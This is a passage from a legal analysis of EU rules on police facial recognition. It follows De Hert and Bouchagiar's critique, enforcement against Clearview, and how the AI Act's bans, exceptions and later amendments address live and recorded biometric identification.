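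On the other hand, the authors stress uncertainty. In 2019 member state governments, meeting in the Council of the EU, maintained that the GDPR already dealt with new technologies, but asked for clarification "as soon as possible" of how it applied to them. For extremely risky uses, the authors would reverse the usual preference for innovation and make developers and police wait for the law.

They also reply that the American laws they reviewed do not have gaps, but at least one does. The Illinois act lists retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of hand or face geometry. It leaves out gait, although they worry about software that recognises people by their walk. The GDPR's definition covers gait because it includes behavioural characteristics.

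The federal moratorium bill in their own material provides a better reply. It covered "facial recognition or other remote biometric recognition", whether live or from recordings. Because it specified the use without limiting the technique, it would still have applied to a new sensor. A ban on identifying passers-by from a distance can be a bright-line rule without mentioning faces.

### The citizens' initiative

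In their 2022 article, De Hert and Bouchagiar turned from American models to a European attempt at a ban. A European Citizens' Initiative (ECI) lets a million people from at least a quarter of the member states ask the Commission to propose a law. The organisers of the Reclaim Your Face campaign wanted a law that would permanently end biometric mass surveillance. De Hert and Bouchagiar found the initiative "particularly promising", saw it as part of a new move towards bans in the EU, and offered ideas for a legislator willing to regulate strictly.

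The European Commission told the initiative's organisers in November 2020 that it could not register the whole proposal because some of the measures did not meet the legal requirements. It announced the initiative's registration in January 2021 (European Commission, 2021). As EDRi's *ECI* explained, a million signatures by 1 May 2022 would have obliged the Commission to meet the organisers and reply formally, though it could still have refused.

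The campaign's petition did not reach a million signatures. Biometric Update's *European privacy advocates urge biometric surveillance prohibition as EC considers AI legislation* reported just over 43,500 in spring 2021. Low turnout for a petition is weak evidence about public opinion, but it ruled out the route the authors had recommended. The campaigners still had an ally in the European Parliament, which in 2021 had called for a ban on police biometric processing that leads to mass surveillance in public spaces. In May 2022 they asked its members to write a prohibition into the AI Act, according to Statewatch's *EU: MEPs called upon to ban biometric mass surveillance*.

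### Clearview and the limits of enforcement

Clearview collects photographs of faces from the internet and sells searches of the resulting database, which held more than three billion images by 2021. De Hert and Bouchagiar questioned whether the company had any legal ground for collecting the images and selling searches of them, and whether European police could lawfully use the results. They also treated the case as proof that regulators achieve more when they work together.

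The British and Australian data protection authorities opened a joint investigation into Clearview in July 2020. In May 2022 the British regulator fined the company £7.5 million, less than half the sum it had first announced, and ordered it to delete the data of UK residents. Italy fined Clearview €20 million, and France ordered it to stop processing data. The paper concludes that national authorities "in the EU" defended citizens by investigating jointly, but the United Kingdom had left the EU before the joint investigation began, and Australia has never been a member. The Italian and French regulators issued their own decisions. Clearview has no office in the EU, so the GDPR rule that puts one lead authority in charge of a cross-border case did not apply.

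Later events have weakened the claim that fines from several countries would together put real pressure on Clearview. Greece and France each fined the company €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. The Dutch authority said earlier penalties did not seem to have changed the company's conduct, and it began to examine whether the directors were personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, which is much closer to what De Hert and Bouchagiar recommend.

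In October 2023 a tribunal overturned the British fine. It held that UK data protection law did not cover the processing because Clearview's customers were by then foreign law enforcement and security agencies. An appeal tribunal rejected that reasoning in October 2025 and sent the case back. More than three years after the fine, judges were still considering whether the regulator had the power to impose it.

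The result in Illinois was clearer. The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under the state's biometric privacy act, and in May 2022 the company settled without admitting liability. It agreed to a permanent nationwide ban on giving most private companies and individuals access to its database, and to a five-year ban, ending in 2027, on serving state and local authorities in Illinois, including the police. The settlement therefore restrained police surveillance less than private use. The authors acknowledge large gaps. Clearview may still work for federal agencies anywhere and for police forces in other states. It did not have to delete what it had already collected, and Illinois residents who want it to block searches for their face must first send the company a photograph.

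In a 2022 keynote address summarised in the 2024 chapter, the data protection scholar Orla Lynskey pointed out that European regulators avoid general statements about facial recognition and prohibit only the specific processing they are examining. The British and French authorities want "settled evidence" of the technology's harmful effects. Italy ordered Clearview to erase data only about people in Italy, and the British order stopped the company from scraping images but did not ban its facial recognition.

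De Hert and Bouchagiar answer by pointing to a settlement in Illinois, which they read as a ban that applies to almost everyone. However, the settlement binds only one company, and the underlying act does not cover the police. Their better answer is that Lynskey has described what happens when regulators must work with general law. Those regulators, they argue, can rule on one company's database, but only a legislature can decide that nobody may identify people in a crowd.

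## The AI Act's rules on police use, measured against these arguments

The European Commission had put that decision before the EU's legislators in April 2021, when it proposed the AI Act. The draft prohibited police from using real-time remote biometric identification in public places, with exceptions. In the last pages of their working paper that October, De Hert and Bouchagiar wrote that the draft's prohibitions "are not real prohibitions" and that the approach as a whole was permissive.

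### The objections of 2021

Seven of their criticisms bear on biometric surveillance:

- The ban covered only live identification, so police could still run matching software on recordings.
- It covered only law enforcement and left other kinds of monitoring alone.
- Its exceptions made it depend on "many ifs".
- In urgent cases, police could start scanning and ask for authorisation during or after the use.
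- Each member state could decide whether to allow the exceptions.
- The rest of the draft managed risks, where the authors wanted respect for fundamental rights, with concrete duties for companies and concrete rights for individuals.
- European companies could go on selling biometric systems to surveillance regimes abroad.

Their account of the draft's second tier is misleading. "High-risk" systems had to meet requirements such as testing, documentation and human oversight. The paper's main text gives only one route into this class, for AI that is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and needs an outside assessment. The other route, a list in Annex III, appears only in a footnote, yet the draft placed remote biometric identification, both live and from recordings, on that list. The Commission had therefore proposed to regulate searches of recordings, though not to ban them.

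In June 2023, the European Parliament voted for a full ban on real-time biometric surveillance. Biometric Update's *EU's provisional AI Act deal limits remote biometrics use after marathon negotiation* described the compromise with the governments that December as a departure from this position.

De Hert's only known comments on the adopted text are a few lines in his November 2024 slides. Neither he nor Bouchagiar appears to have revisited their 2021 objections, so any assessment of how the final Act meets them is based on their arguments and is not their own view.

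### Live identification

The official text, the European Union's *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless the use is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. Under Article 5(1)(h), police may:

- search for specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing persons;
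- prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
- locate or identify someone suspected of an offence in Annex II that carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Annex II lists 16 offences, including terrorism, murder and rape. The draft used the European arrest warrant's 32 categories, which include fraud and forgery, and required the offence to carry a maximum sentence of at least three years.

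None of this authorises a police force to do anything. Under Article 5(5), a state that wants its police to use the exceptions must first pass a law with detailed rules, including which of the purposes and offences it accepts. Without such a law, live scanning by the police remains illegal. With one, the procedure is as follows:

1. The police assess the impact on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database. Urgency excuses late registration, but not a missing assessment.
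2. They ask a court or an independent administrative authority to authorise each use. It may agree only if objective evidence or clear indications show that the use is necessary and proportionate, and limited in time, place and the people sought.
3. In an urgent case they may start first, but must request authorisation within 24 hours. If the answer is no, they must stop at once and delete all data and results.
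4. They notify the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act, and the data protection authority. Both report every year to the Commission, which publishes aggregated figures.

Article 5(2) adds that police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a "specifically targeted individual". This could greatly reduce false alerts. In the stadium example, the watchlist held 1,000 people, of whom five were in the crowd. If the police had grounds to look for only those five that day and the judge cut the list to match, the expected number of false alerts would fall from 50 to 0.25 at the same error rate. That is about one false alert for every four such crowds, though the cameras would still scan all 50,000 faces.

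### Recorded footage

Article 26(10) governs "post" identification and is much looser. Police may use it in a targeted search for someone suspected or convicted of any criminal offence, but they need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours. An administrative authority may grant this authorisation, subject to review by a court, and the article does not require that authority to be independent. Police may not use the software in an untargeted way, without any link to an offence, a criminal proceeding, a threat of crime or a missing person.

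The Act also makes an exception for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" from objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. A detective who checks a CCTV still of a burglar against a database of known people can probably rely on this exception, and such checks are the more common police use in the EU. Svenja Hahn, a liberal member of the European Parliament, objected that the text let police search recordings without court approval, and said negotiators had not agreed to this in December 2023 (interview in Biometric Update, *AI Act facial recognition loopholes are an ‘attack on civil rights’*).

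The Act's effect therefore depends largely on where live identification ends. Its definition of "real-time" includes short delays, so that police cannot avoid the ban by waiting a moment, but it sets no limit in minutes. Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024), a commentary on the distinction, is subtitled "Much ado about nothing?" That worry is fair when police film a crowd and search the recording the next morning, but it would be too harsh a verdict on the live rules, which do stop police from scanning the same crowd for petty offenders.

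### How far the adopted text meets the objections

| Objection in 2021 | Adopted Act | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Covers only live use | Restricts searches of recordings but does not ban them | Partly met |
| Covers only law enforcement | Keeps this limit | Unmet |
| Exceptions too broad | Shortens the list of offences; extends the search for missing children to all missing persons | Partly met |
| Scanning before authorisation | Still allows it, with a 24-hour deadline and deletion after a refusal | Partly met |
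| National discretion | Keeps it, and lets states be stricter | Unmet |
| Risk management in place of rights | Adds impact assessments, complaints and a right to an explanation | Partly met |
| Exports | Regulates AI systems "in the Union" | Unmet |

The second objection is weaker than it looks because the GDPR already prohibits most private face matching unless an exception applies. According to Recital 39 of the Act, which DATUREX reproduces, national data protection authorities have used this prohibition to stop remote biometric identification outside law enforcement.

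The new deadline for urgent cases offers little protection at short events. Police could scan the whole crowd at a two-hour football match, apply for authorisation the next morning and be refused. They would then have to delete the results, but they might already have stopped several people.

De Hert and Bouchagiar's complaint about national discretion is hard to reconcile with their own proposals. For live identification, Article 5 works much like the American moratorium bill they praised, except that each of the 27 national parliaments can lift the ban. The American bill set stricter requirements for the content of such a law, since Article 5 does not require national legislators to set minimum accuracy rates.

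The Act now lets anyone complain to the market surveillance authority, and people can ask for an explanation of certain decisions based mainly on a high-risk system. Neither right helps a passer-by whose face produced no match, because there is no decision to explain and they may never learn of the scan. The authors had pointed to New York City's Tenant Data Privacy Act, which lets tenants sue for $200 to $1,000 if a landlord unlawfully sells the data from a keyless entry system. The AI Act has no equivalent, and it leaves each member state to decide how far its public authorities can be fined.

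The export objection is correct but too narrow. Article 5(1)(h) prohibits only the *use* of live identification by police, so a company may sell the equipment inside the EU as well as outside it. EU export law can require a licence for some surveillance technology, but licences are decided case by case, which is a kind of control the authors distrust.

They would find more to like in Article 5(1)(e), which bans AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban has no exceptions, applies to both companies and police, and covers sale as well as use. It is the closest the Act comes to a bright-line rule on facial recognition, and it describes Clearview's business. However, its wording prohibits only the system that does the scraping. Whether a European officer may search a database that someone else has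 scraped still depends mainly on the Law Enforcement Directive.

### When a match is the only evidence

Articles 5(3) and 26(10) of the AI Act both forbid police from relying solely on the software's output for a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. This closes most of the gap between the Directive and Washington State's rule on probable cause. Because the test is what the decision is based on, an arrest based only on a match is unlawful even if a human ordered it.

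Washington's rule still differs from the Act's in two ways. First, it uses a standard of evidence that American courts apply every day, while European judges will have to work out how much more than a match is enough. The Act separately requires two people to verify an identification, but this does not settle the question, because two officers looking at the same pair of photographs add no new evidence. States may also exempt the police from this requirement. Second, it is unclear whether a brief street check counts as an adverse legal effect under the Act. If it does not, the Act's rule would not help most of the people flagged in the 50 false alerts at the stadium.

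Washington's rules are also more open, since they require public consultation and notice to defendants. European police send their impact assessment to a regulator and register the system in a non-public part of the EU database.

### One authorisation and two tests

A judge who authorises a scan under Article 5(3) decides whether that particular use is necessary and proportionate. Under the legality test, the law itself must be clear enough for people to know what the police may do, so a judge's authorisation cannot make up for a vague statute.

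Article 5 supplies about half of the six safeguards that the Strasbourg Court listed in *Weber and Saravia*. Annex II names the offences, though only for the third purpose. The rule on targeted individuals limits whom the police may look for, and the authorisation must limit the duration, although the Act sets no maximum. The Act leaves national law and the Directive to regulate how police examine and store the images, whom they may share them with and when they must erase them after a lawful scan. A state that only copied Article 5 into its law would risk failing the legality test. On De Hert's account of *Breyer*, the danger is that a court would then treat the judge's approval as making up for the missing rules.

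The Act improves on some of the case law on necessity. Article 5(2) requires the authority to consider the consequences, including their scale, for "all persons concerned". The judge must therefore take 50,000 scanned faces into account, which the Court of Appeal declined to do in *Bridges*.

But Article 5(3) also makes it easy to skip part of the necessity test. It requires the authority to check in particular that the use is limited to what is strictly necessary in time, area and people. De Hert criticised the EU Court of Justice for asking this easier question in *Digital Rights Ireland*. A judge could limit the scan to two hours, one gate and five names without asking whether officers could have found the five people at home. A single authorisation can settle necessity if the judge asks that question, but it cannot settle legality.

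### Guidelines, national laws and delays

The ban on live use has applied since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission published its non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, states that applying Article 5 "requires a case-by-case assessment", which is more or less the opposite of what De Hert means by a bright-line rule. The guidelines confirm that remote identification outside the ban counts as high-risk, according to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices*.

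They also address a gap that the 2021 objections did not cover. The adopted Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security. Biometric Update's *All eyes on AI Act exemptions*, which reports on an investigation of more than 100 documents, says that France, supported by eight other governments, had sought amendments that would let police and border agencies get round the ban. It gives the example of police monitoring a climate protest on national security grounds. The word "exclusively" should prevent a police force from relying on the exemption for cameras it also uses in ordinary policing, and eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission wants the exclusions read narrowly.

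National law can widen or narrow police use of biometric surveillance. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* stresses that states may extend the ban at any time. German data protection authorities took a position close to De Hert's in September 2024, when their chairman, Alexander Roßnagel, called for a specific legal basis for measures that interfere so deeply with many people's rights (quoted in Biometric Update's *Europol report highlights FRT's role in policing as civil rights concerns intensify*).

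In spring 2025, a few months before the Pride march in Budapest, Hungary extended police facial recognition to petty offences, including attendance at a banned assembly. Annex II does not list these offences, so live scanning to identify marchers would break the Act. If the police matched recordings afterwards, whether that was legal under the Act would depend on Article 26(10), which does not apply yet.

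The Act's rules for Annex III systems, which include biometric identification, were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), moved the date to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then need not comply until 2 August 2030 unless their design changes significantly. This grace period covers a product model rather than each copy, so a police force could buy an older product in 2029 and still have until August 2030 to comply. Until the rules apply, the Directive's "strictly necessary" standard and national law are the main limits on searches of recordings.

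The delay also makes one requirement for live use unclear. Article 5(2) already requires a fundamental rights impact assessment "as provided for in Article 27", but Article 27 does not apply until December 2027. The better reading is that police need the assessment now, because the ban and its conditions are in force.

The legislators amended Article 5 in 2026 to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. These bans start on 2 December 2026. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the legislators did not change the rules on live identification.

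### Whether to have exceptions at all

In a joint opinion of June 2021, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a much simpler rule, a general ban on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, "in any context". The ban would cover faces, gait, voice and keystrokes, and would apply to private companies as well as the police. De Hert and Bouchagiar cite the opinion in support of their criticism. EDRi, the network behind Reclaim Your Face, also campaigns for a full ban, though it welcomes the Act's partial ban as a precedent.

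A general ban is easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to find live matching switched on to establish a breach. With exceptions, a city allowed to scan on ten days a year must also keep the cameras and software ready for the other 355. But a ban would prevent police from scanning a railway station for an abducted child. Recital 33, reproduced by SpringLex, justifies the exceptions on this ground, describing them as narrowly defined situations in which a substantial public interest outweighs the risks.

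Asress Gikay, a legal scholar at Brunel University London, takes a position closer to the legislators'. Writing about British policing in the *Cambridge Law Journal* in 2023, he argued for regulating live facial recognition incrementally instead of banning it. Incremental regulation lets the law respond to the technology's observed effects, but it exposes people to the technology before legislators know what those effects are.

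Catherine Jasserand, who works on biometrics and data protection at the University of Groningen, discusses the principle of necessity in her chapter of *Next Democratic Frontiers for Facial Recognition Technology (FRT)*, edited by Menéndez González and Mobilio (2025). A strict necessity test could allow the search for the child, but the police would have to show why giving the child's photograph to officers at the station would not be enough. Many routine deployments would fail the test because the police would lack such evidence.

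The difference between strict necessity and ordinary regulated use depends on how often the authorities refuse requests for authorisation. The annual reports under Article 5(6) must include the number of decisions on these requests and their results. If the authorities approve nearly every request, the argument for a general ban becomes much stronger.
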